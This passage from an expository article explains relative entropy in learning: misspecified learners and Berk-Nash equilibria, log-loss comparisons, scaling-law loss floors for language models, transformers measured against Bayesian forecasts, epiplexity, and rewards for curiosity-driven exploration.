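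Always pulling lever 1 is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in the example above. Both hypotheses about lever 2 then have K = 0, so the learner can put any weight on each, and lever 1 is optimal if the weight on 0.9 is below one third. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the learner's behaviour produces no evidence against the belief that motivates it.

If none of the learner's hypotheses is true, which one fits best can depend on how the learner behaves. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10, so it should always charge 2. It believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true averages require a = 42 and b = 4, both outside these ranges.

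| Behaviour | Closest hypothesis | Expected revenue at price 2 | Expected revenue at price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charges 10 | For example, a = 37, b = 3.5 | 60 | 20 |
| Always charges 2 | a = 40, b = 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 | a = 40, b = 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the monopolist always charges 10, it comes to believe that 2 would be better. If it always charges 2, its forecasts for that price become exactly right, but the same line greatly overestimates sales at 10, so it wants to raise the price. The only equilibrium is the mixture in the last row, where the two prices look equally good to the monopolist but its forecasts are wrong at both, with an average relative entropy of 0.52 nats per period.

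Esponda and Pouzo prove that a Berk-Nash equilibrium exists when the numbers of actions and outcomes are finite. They also show that if Bayesian learners' behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. They assume that the learners maximise only their current payoff, and they add small random variations to the payoffs so that behaviour changes smoothly with beliefs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle down, and Fudenberg and colleagues credit Yaw Nyarko with showing in 1991 that a misspecified learner can cycle instead. Learners that always optimise exactly may also be unable to reach some equilibria.

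A learner with a false model can still make good decisions. In another example, a worker's tax rate rises with her income. If she thinks she pays a constant share of her income, she learns her average rate, underestimates the tax on additional income and works too much. If she fits a straight line to her tax bills, and chance variations in her income are normally distributed, she learns the correct average rate on additional income. She then works the optimal amount, even though the tax schedule isn't a straight line.

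In a third example, an instructor praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, and her comments have no effect. She ignores that a better performance usually follows an unusually bad one, and a worse performance usually follows an unusually good one. If she criticises everything below average and praises the rest, she concludes that criticism raises the next score by 0.8 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by as much. She therefore starts to criticise some above-average performances. Suppose that criticising such a performance lowers her utility by twice the amount by which it exceeded the average. In equilibrium she criticises 81% of performances. She praises only the best 19%, which are followed by the largest falls, so she believes that praise lowers the next score by 1.4 standard deviations.

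## Tracking progress when the true distribution is unknown

Calculating a learner's relative entropy requires the environment's true probabilities, but outside constructed examples the learner sees only outcomes. Its log loss on those outcomes includes both the relative entropy and the environment's own entropy, which is usually unknown. The environment's entropy cancels when we compare two learners, or earlier and later versions of one learner, so we can measure how far relative entropy has fallen without knowing how much is left. Estimating the remainder requires an estimate of the environment's entropy, and current estimates for text are rough.

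### Comparing learners by log loss

Expected log loss is entropy plus relative entropy, and the entropy is the same for any two learners predicting the same observations. The difference between their expected log losses therefore equals the difference between their relative entropies. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, a learner that assigns heads a probability of 0.65 has an expected log loss of 0.800 bits per flip, and one that assigns 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.759. Anyone can estimate the difference of 0.041 bits from a record of flips, without knowing the true probability.

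The estimate's sampling error is much smaller if both learners forecast the same flips. The second learner loses 0.107 bits less than the first on each heads and 0.222 bits more on each tails, so the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.132 bits per flip. After about 40 flips, the expected difference is twice its standard error. If the learners forecast separate flips, one may happen to see more tails, and reaching the same precision takes about 870 flips each.

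A small sample can fail to reveal a large error about a rare event. In the earlier example with three outcomes, belief B was nearly right about the two common outcomes but gave the third a probability of 0.001%, when its true probability is 1%. The third outcome never appears in 37% of samples of 100 observations. Belief B then predicts the sample at least as well as the true probabilities do, so the sample contains no evidence of the error.

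The observations also have to be new to the learner. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and a learner who sees nine heads in ten flips comes to believe that the probability of heads is 0.9. Its average log loss on those ten flips is 0.469 bits, well below the coin's entropy of 0.722 bits, but its expected loss on new flips is 0.786 bits. The problem is worse for models that generate images. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) points out that a training loss near zero typically means that such a model reproduces its training examples. One solution is to score each observation before the learner updates on it.

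In some problems the true distribution is known to have zero entropy. Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, assume that every input has exactly one correct label, so a model's log loss equals its relative entropy. They define a learning process as a sequence of models with falling log loss, and prove that if the loss goes to zero, so does the entropy of the models' forecasts. The reverse isn't true, since a model that is certain of the wrong labels also makes forecasts with zero entropy.

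### Fitted floors for language models

A language model forecasts the next token of a text, usually a word or part of one, from the tokens before it. Its log loss tends to fall in a regular way as the model and its training data grow. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to this trend. The most common one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 in a study known as Chinchilla, is

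loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

where N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and T is the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink towards zero as N and T grow, so they are the reducible part of the loss, and E is the floor. If the formula is correct and ever larger models would eventually forecast perfectly, then E is the entropy of the text and the reducible part is the relative entropy.

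An earlier formula, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had no floor, so it implied that the loss would approach zero. The two studies also disagreed about how loss depends on computing power. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes this mainly to the 2020 study using small models and not counting the parameters that represent individual tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the program used for the 2022 fit had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published values. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but there were probably fewer than 500. The 2022 study's advice on balancing model size against data has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice hardly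 changes under three interpretations of the model sizes that differ by up to 15.2%.

Even a correct fitting procedure may not determine the floor, because the formula has five unknown numbers and researchers often have only a few dozen training runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed data for which two fits, each with an error within 1% of the lowest possible, give estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differ by a factor of 75. For four published sets of runs, they found alternative fits at least as good as the one the standard method returned, and the estimates from these differed by factors of 14 to 146.

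In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) estimated a floor for web text from August 2026 by fitting a single floor to five families of models. They chose this text because most of the models could not have trained on it. Their estimate was 0.317 nats per byte (a byte is about one character of English), with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.352. The floor can't be higher than a loss that some model has already achieved, so they cut the top of the range to 0.334, the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. The table shows what three possible floors imply for three models.

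| Model | Log loss, nats per byte | Relative entropy if the floor is 0.260 | If it is 0.317 | If it is 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.061 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.080 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.074 | 0.016 | 0 |

The gaps between the models are the same in every column, apart from rounding. But Qwen2.5-72B could be less than twice as far from the truth as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, or almost five times as far. It is also possible that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has nothing left to learn about this text.

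Disagreement between models gives a lower limit on their average relative entropy, without requiring an estimate of the true distribution's entropy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pool the forecasts of several models by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The pooled forecast has a lower log loss than the models' average. Both losses include the same entropy, so the difference between them is the reduction in relative entropy. Relative entropy can't be negative, so the models' average must be at least as large as this reduction. For public models with about a billion parameters, the fitted reduction from pooling many models is 0.02 to 0.03 nats per byte.

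This limit leaves out every error the models share. With the floor at 0.317, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues project that disagreement would account for only 13% to 33% of the relative entropy of models with a trillion parameters. This percentage grows with model size in all their fits, because disagreement shrinks more slowly than the shared errors.

### When the floor is the entropy

The entropy of text depends on how much of it the forecaster can see. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats the floor on a model's loss as the lowest loss possible from the available context, so more parameters and training data can't reduce it, but more context can reduce part of it. Shannon had people guess the next character of a text, and he thought the entropy levelled off at about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds that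 in many texts the entropy keeps falling up to at least 10,000 characters. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that a model's loss approaches the entropy for a given context length from above. A floor fitted to models with short contexts may therefore be too high for models with longer ones.

The estimated floor also depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that on the same data, the Chinchilla formula gives a substantial floor, while the newer Farseer formula gives one near zero. Its justification for the lower value is that in a finite collection, a long enough passage occurs only once, so what follows it is certain. However, this is true only of the collection. In a record of fair coin flips, any long enough run of results also occurs only once, but the next new flip still has an entropy of 1 bit.

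Fitting separate floors to different kinds of model can also mislead. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) points out that two architectures with the same data and forecasting task must have the same floor, so separately fitted floors may just absorb other differences between the architectures. If the loss isn't log loss, converting the floor to bits requires more assumptions. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) converts a floor in squared error to about 2.30 bits per hidden measurement of gene activity by assuming normally distributed errors with equal variance.

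Finally, entropy ignores how much computation prediction takes. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small random seed into a long string of digits that look random. If it expands a 256-bit seed into a million binary digits, the entropy of the string is at most 256 bits. But if the generator is secure, no learner with realistic computing power can predict the digits noticeably better than chance, so its loss stays at about 1 bit per digit. A floor fitted to such learners would be at that level, and nearly all of it would be relative entropy. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss that remains for a learner with limited computing time "time-bounded entropy".

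### Networks against exact Bayesian forecasts

Researchers who choose the environment know its probabilities and can measure relative entropy directly. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, did this with transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained the networks on sequences from artificial sources and drew new probabilities for every sequence. Training could therefore teach a network only what the sources had in common, and the network had to infer the rest from each sequence as it read it. Their benchmark was a Bayesian learner whose hypothesis set contains every source they could have drawn, weighted by its probability of being drawn.

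If the test sources come from the same family, the network's average step divergence splits into two parts, as it does for Li and Teng's approximate mixtures. The first is the Bayesian learner's step divergence, which comes from not knowing the source. The second is the relative entropy from the Bayesian forecast to the network's, which is the network's own error.

In the simplest test, one network trained on coins whose probability of heads was 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any probability between 0 and 1. Feder and Urbanke tested both on new sequences from the first kind of coin. Over 256 flips, the first network's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, and the difference between the matching Bayesian learners was 2.290 bits, each with a standard error of 0.015. The earlier formula for total divergence gives 3.28 bits for a learner with a uniform prior, and a learner with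 two equally weighted hypotheses has a total of almost 1 bit, so the predicted difference is nearly the same.

A harder source had 16 symbols. Each symbol stood for a pair of hidden states that changed independently, and the matching of symbols to pairs was different in every sequence. The table below gives the step divergence after 1,024 symbols.

| Forecaster | Step divergence, bits |
|---|---|
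| Exact Bayesian learner | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer networks with more training (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian learner that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer networks (two runs) | 0.143 and 0.134 |

The two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian learner that never looks for the hidden pairs. The eight-layer networks found nearly all the structure, but they also had more training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

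Feder and Urbanke also tested networks on sources outside the training family, which makes the Bayesian learner misspecified. In one test, they scrambled the labels of a source whose table had been fixed during training. The Bayesian learner still assumed two independent hidden states, and its step divergence after 1,024 symbols was 2.299 bits. The network's was 2.309 bits, so it matched the Bayesian learner as closely here as it had when that learner predicted well. In another test, they changed the transition probabilities of one or both hidden states partway through a sequence. Changing both should add twice as much divergence for the Bayesian learner as changing one, or 0.345 bits. The network's added divergence was 0.350 bits.

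These sources had at most 64 symbols and the networks at most 26 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. A network whose forecasts match a Bayesian learner's may still not track probabilities internally as that learner does, since Wen and colleagues proved that two filters can have matching outputs but very different internal quantities.

Different forecasts can have the same entropy, so comparing entropies isn't enough to show that two forecasts match. For example, forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 for heads both have an entropy of 0.722 bits, but the relative entropy between them is 1.2 bits. For this reason, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses the entropy of a network's forecasts as a first test, then confirms the match with relative entropy. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) compares networks with two Bayesian learners, one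 that has memorised the training sources and one that generalises to new ones. It averages the relative entropies in both directions, so unlike the differences above, its results aren't amounts of extra log loss.

### The area under a loss curve

A loss curve shows a learner's log loss on each new observation as training goes on. The area between this curve and the environment's entropy is, on average, the total divergence. Since the entropy is usually unknown, one can use the loss of the fully trained learner instead:

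area = Σ ( loss on observation i before learning from it − final learner's loss on observation i )

This area is a difference between two code lengths. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained learners. The sender encodes each observation using the learner's current forecast, and both sides then train on that observation. The total message length is the sum of the log losses, and by the end the receiver has the data and the trained learner. If the receiver had started with the trained learner, the message would have been shorter by the area, so the area estimates the number of bits needed to describe what the learner has learned. On 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, Laplace's rule has an average total loss of about 1,004 bits, of which about 4 come from having to learn the coin's bias.

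Finzi and colleagues use this idea to measure how much structure a data set contains for a learner with limited computing time. Among all forecasting programs that run within a given time, they take the one that minimises

length of the program + its expected log loss on the data

with both terms in bits. The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, and its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy. Random digits have low epiplexity because a very short program forecasts them as well as anything can. A repeating pattern also has low epiplexity, because a short program forecasts it almost perfectly.

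Searching through all programs is impossible, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how short a description of the best one could be. Their quick estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. It isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and decoding such a short description might exceed the time limit. In their more careful method, a student network trains on data that a teacher network generates, and the student's description length is roughly the sum of D(teacher‖student) over the training steps. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long as the quick estimate. The quick estimate is typically several times larger, but the two usually rank similar data sets in the same order.

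One test of epiplexity used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Networks were trained to forecast the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, because the pattern is simple. Under rule 30, it didn't fall at all. Under rule 54, it kept falling slowly, which gave the highest epiplexity of the three. Among natural data, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable with the computing power used.

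A learner with high epiplexity isn't necessarily close to the truth. In another experiment with rule 54, estimated epiplexity fell abruptly once the networks had enough computing power to simulate the rule step by step, because the simulation is shorter to describe than the shortcuts smaller networks had learned. The area under a single loss curve can be even more misleading, because if two learners reach the same final loss, the slower one has the larger area even though it has made no more progress.

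### Rewards for exploring

An agent that chooses its own observations needs to know where it can learn something. A common method is to give it an extra internal reward for exploring. If that reward is the size of its forecasting error, the agent can get stuck observing unpredictable noise. Suppose it can watch either a coin it knows to be fair or the coin with probability 0.8, which it considers equally likely to have probability 0.8 or 0.5. Its expected log loss is always 1 bit on the fair coin, but on the other coin it starts at 0.800 bits and falls towards 0.722. An agent rewarded for log loss therefore keeps watching the fair coin and learns nothing. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that keeps watching a television showing static.

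An agent rewarded for information gain gets no reward for watching the fair coin, because the flips never change its beliefs. But calculating information gain requires a probability distribution over hypotheses, which takes a lot of computation for large neural networks. A learner can also gain information while its beliefs move away from the truth.

Another option is to reward learning progress, the fall in forecasting error. On the fair coin, the expected progress is zero. On the other coin, one flip lowers the expected log loss from 0.800 to 0.791 bits, and relative entropy falls by the same amount. This option can fail to reward observations whose benefit comes later. In the earlier example with coins of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, if the coin was fair, the first flip always made the next forecast worse, even though it made the second flip informative.

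Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed a version called learning progress monitoring. One network predicts the next observation, and a second learns to predict the error that the first would have made before its latest update. The reward is the log of the predicted old error minus the log of the actual new one. On pure noise the two errors are about equal, so the reward averages about zero. In a test with images of digits, the reward disappeared for both predictable and random images after about 150 steps. An earlier method designed to subtract the noise took about 400 steps, and until then it gave the two kinds of image different rewards.

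In a simulated maze with 2,176 possible positions, agents that used the method visited an average of 1,434 positions when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when one action produced random images. Both were the best results of any method tested. Hou and colleagues write that the method also did best in the maze without noise, but their figure shows the best result there, 1,276 positions, for a different method that rewards distance from places already visited.

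In another task, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In the noisy version, one action replaces what the agent sees with random numbers. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds the agents covered.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several forecasting networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
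| Error in forecasting what the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced the score of learning progress the least, but without noise its score was far below the best. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied by about 15 percentage points between them. In Atari games, learning progress came first in four of six comparisons. When some actions in Space Invaders produced random images, its score fell by 3.9%, while the method that had been best without noise scored zero.

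Hou and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an idealised version of the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. The theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that the reward rises and falls with information gain, because a lower bound allows a larger reward to go with a smaller gain.

### Errors that an average hides

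A low average relative entropy can hide a serious error in a rare situation. Suppose a kind of question appears once in 10,000 tokens, and a language model gives the correct next token a probability of one half when it should be certain. The model loses 1 bit each time, but this adds only 0.0001 bits per token to its average loss, which is far too little to notice when the floor is so uncertain. Li and Teng's rare prefixes are an extreme case of this problem.

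Small errors can also build up over many steps. Suppose the right continuation of a text is certain at every step, and a model gives it a probability of 0.999. Its loss is only 0.0014 bits per step, but its chance of producing 1,000 correct steps in a row is 37%. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies how much data a learner needs to forecast the last symbol of a run of M steps. If the training runs show every step, the data needed to learn a single step to within a relative entropy of ε/M is always enough to learn the last symbol to within ε. In some constructed cases, learning the last symbol to within ε takes arbitrarily many times more data than learning a single step to within ε.

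In data with many dimensions, relative entropy can be almost unaffected by whether a model has found the most important hidden factor. Maillard and Goldt consider a bell curve in many dimensions whose variance is 1 in every direction except one, where a hidden factor raises it to 1 + β. The model estimates all the variances and correlations from samples. Its relative entropy falls gradually as the number of samples grows, but the model finds the special direction only above a sharp threshold of 1/β² samples per dimension.

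With 1,000 dimensions and β = 0.5, the threshold is 4,000 samples. After 3,500 samples, the model's estimate of the special direction is still almost unrelated to the true one, and its relative entropy is about 120 nats. But a model that treated the special direction like the others and was right about everything else would have a relative entropy of only 0.05 nats, far lower than that of a model that had found the special direction but made small errors in the other 999. With β = 4, the threshold is only about 63 samples, so the model begins to find the special direction long before its relative entropy has fallen much.

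Maillard and Goldt found a similar separation in networks that generate photographs of faces. As the training sets grew, networks trained on separate photographs gradually produced more similar images, but their agreement about the leading hidden factor rose abruptly. Maillard and Goldt warn that a model that generates good samples can still mislead a scientist who wants to know what produced the data. They suggest using a different distance for that purpose, based on the single direction in which the two distributions differ most.

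### Lower loss and better performance

For some tasks, a low log loss guarantees good performance. If every input has one correct label, each wrong guess has a log loss of at least 1 bit, as in the earlier case of guessing the next symbol. This means a model's error rate can't exceed its average log loss in bits, so a model with an average loss of 0.05 bits is wrong at most 5% of the time. The earlier bounds on decisions also apply to any learner that acts on its forecasts without affecting what it observes. Finzi and colleagues provide some experimental support too, reporting that a method for selecting training text led to both lower log loss on other collections of text and better results on other tasks.

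These guarantees cover only tasks that use the forecasts. Developers often train a network to forecast and then adapt it to another task, where it benefits from the structure it has learned. Finzi and colleagues trained two groups of networks on the same chess games. One group's data listed the moves before the final position, and the other's listed the final position first. The entropy of a game is the same either way, because the moves determine the position. The networks given the position first had a higher log loss, so their relative entropy from the truth was also higher. After further training on new tasks, they solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were significantly better at judging which side was ahead.

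Finzi and colleagues suggest that working out the moves from the final position forces a network to learn more about how positions arise. The experiment compares networks with different forecasting tasks, so it doesn't show that a higher loss on the same task helps. Finzi and colleagues also caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good results on a particular task, because the structure a network has learned may be irrelevant to that task.
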